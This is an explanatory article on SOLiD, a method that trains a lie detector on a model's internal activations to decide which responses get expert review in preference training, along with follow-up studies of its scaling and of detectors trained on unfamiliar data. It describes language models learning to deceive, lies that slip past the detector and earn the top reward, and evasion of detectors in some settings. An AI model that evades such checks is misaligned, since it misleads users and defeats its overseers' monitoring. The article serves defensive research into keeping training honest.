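The method addresses a weakness of preference training. Cheap reviewers sometimes prefer a plausible lie to an honest answer, which teaches the model to lie, and having experts check every answer would cost too much. SOLiD rations the experts' time:

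1. Experts label a small set of responses as truthful or deceptive, and the developer trains a lie detector on them.
2. The detector scores the responses in a much larger collection and flags those above a threshold.
3. Experts judge the flagged responses, and cheap reviewers judge the rest.
4. The developer uses these judgements to train a reward model, and then the language model, in the usual way.

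The detector is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Its inputs are the numbers in the middle layer of the original language model at the end of a response, so training the language model doesn't change the detector.

Cundy and Gleave tested SOLiD on DolusChat, their collection of about 65,000 prompts, each with one truthful and one deceptive response. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app that has just recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful response describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that anything happened.

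No people did the large-scale labelling. The program simulated both kinds of reviewer by giving an unflagged lie a reward of 2, a truthful response 1 and a flagged lie −1. It then chose the preferred response at random, using the same formula that links reward-model scores to preferences. An unflagged lie beats the truth 73% of the time, and a flagged lie beats it 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5%, but their rewards imply 12%.)

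The true positive rate is so important because the reward model can learn to reward some lies from the examples the detector misses. In 10,000 pairs, a detector that catches 99% of lies misses 100, and the simulated reviewers prefer about 73 of those to the truth. A detector that catches 60% misses 4,000, and the reviewers prefer about 2,900 of those.

Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that lies that the detector misses still earn the highest reward. With GRPO, they obtained honest models when either the detector's true positive rate or the KL regularisation was high enough. FAR.AI's *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), which used a detector as a direct penalty, reliably obtained honest models when both the KL regularisation and the penalty were high enough. Both studies found evasion in some other settings.

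### Larger models

SOLiD could work better on larger models because their activations separate lies from honest answers more cleanly, or worse because their reward models may learn more accurately which lies the reviewers favour. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six smaller Qwen 3 models.

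With a fixed KL penalty weight, some models would have moved further from their starting points than others. The program therefore adjusted the weight during training to hold the KL divergence near 0.15, much as an adaptive multiplier does. Each adjustment depended on the current gap from the target, the accumulated gap and how fast the divergence was rising. Ordinary multipliers respond late, and reacting to the rate of rise helps with this delay. The divergence stayed close to its target.

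Hollinsworth and colleagues measured honesty by having GPT-4o read the context and the trained model's response and judge whether the response was deceptive. Cundy and Gleave had used GPT-4o, among other models, to write DolusChat, but its verdicts on the trained models' responses played no part in training, so the researchers could check them to see whether a low detector score meant honesty. Undetected deception is the share of all responses that GPT-4o judged deceptive but the detector did not flag.

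With a true positive rate of 99% during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% in the 405-billion-parameter one. The largest model had only one training run, but the downward trend is still clear without that model at true positive rates of at least 80%. The Qwen models showed a similar trend at 90% and 99%, but no statistically significant trend at 70% or below.

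Better detection of a model's lies seems to explain only a small part of the fall in undetected deception, since detected deception was also generally low when the true positive rate was 90% or more. The 14% figure is less certain. GPT-4o agreed with human judgements on 86% of responses, so its error rate may be as large as the rate of deception it was measuring. The fall from 34% is better evidence, provided that GPT-4o makes similar mistakes on small and large models.

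The detector's threshold also affects the figure. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a response as detected only if its score exceeded 0.999, whatever threshold they had used during labelling. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the detector caught only about 80% of lies at a threshold of 0.999, so some of the "undetected" lies would probably have been flagged during labelling. Others would have been hard to catch at any threshold. For one prompt, an undetected deceptive response scored 0.0009, while a truthful response scored 0.0043.

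Better detection may explain only part of the improvement with model size, because the detectors were very accurate on every model, with AUCs above 0.98. In most of Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparisons, how deceptive a language model was just before reinforcement learning predicted its final deception about as well as how strongly the reward model favoured undetected lies. Larger models were less deceptive before reinforcement learning, and the KL limit kept them close to that starting point. The analysis compared finished runs and did not vary the two factors separately, so it can only suggest causes.

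GPT-4o also checked the responses for repetitive or garbled text, but the results show that such a check is a poor measure of honesty. Nearly all the responses of the smallest Qwen model began with "Unfortunately", followed by a stock phrase. A quality measure would rightly penalise that, but many of those responses were truthful.

### When the detector meets unfamiliar text

In the main experiments, the detector was trained on examples from the same dataset as the text it screened. A developer without labelled lies of the right kind may have to use a detector trained on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried two alternative training sets: MASK, which has 1,000 examples that put a model under varying pressure to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts, which has 612 simple statements, half of them false.

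The substitute detectors led to about as little undetected deception as the original, but they flagged many more honest responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues give these false positive rates for detectors that catch 90% of lies:

| Detector's training data | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Qwen, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat, as in the main experiments | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
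| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

The experts would review 30 of every 10,000 honest responses with the original Llama detector, and between 4,300 and 6,700 with the MASK detectors for Qwen. At the Qwen rates, the method saves the experts little time.

A detector can wrongly flag truthful responses just because they come from a different model than its training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on responses from other companies' models, then applied it to responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At thresholds that gave high true positive rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful responses. They advise developers to train the detector on the same kind of text that they will use to train the model.

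The table may understate the difficulty because its true positive rates are measured on the new text, which a developer couldn't do without labelled lies from such text. A threshold carried over from the old data might produce fewer false alarms than the table suggests but miss more lies.

A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, needs no experts after the detector is trained. It gives every flagged response a reward of −1, even if the response is honest. With detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, undetected deception was roughly 10% to 20%, similar to ordinary SOLiD. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that this similarity depends on a low false positive rate, but they found no increase in deception in a test where the rate reached about 50%.

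The simulated rewards help to explain that result. If the detector flags both responses in a pair, both get a reward of −1 and each is equally likely to win. If it flags only the lie, the truthful response wins 88% of the time. If it flags half of the truthful responses and nearly all of the lies, the truthful response still wins about 69% of comparisons. But every pair in DolusChat contains one truthful and one deceptive response. Real reviewers also compare honest answers that differ in usefulness, and falsely flagging the better answer could make the worse one win. DolusChat has no measure of usefulness, so these experiments could not detect that effect.

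### Checking with something other than the detector

Cundy and Gleave recommend monitoring the trained model with a detector that had no role in labelling. How much this helps depends on how different that detector is from the one used for labelling, since two detectors that learned from the same examples may miss the same lies. Expert review of a random sample of unflagged answers avoids this problem if the experts can recognise the lies.

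In DolusChat, GPT-4o could show whether a low detector score meant that the model was honest, because the conversation always contains the evidence against each lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that a monitor that reads only the text would outperform their detector in this setting. A detector that uses a model's internal activations would be most valuable where the text doesn't contain the evidence, but a judge like GPT-4o could not check the model's honesty there.
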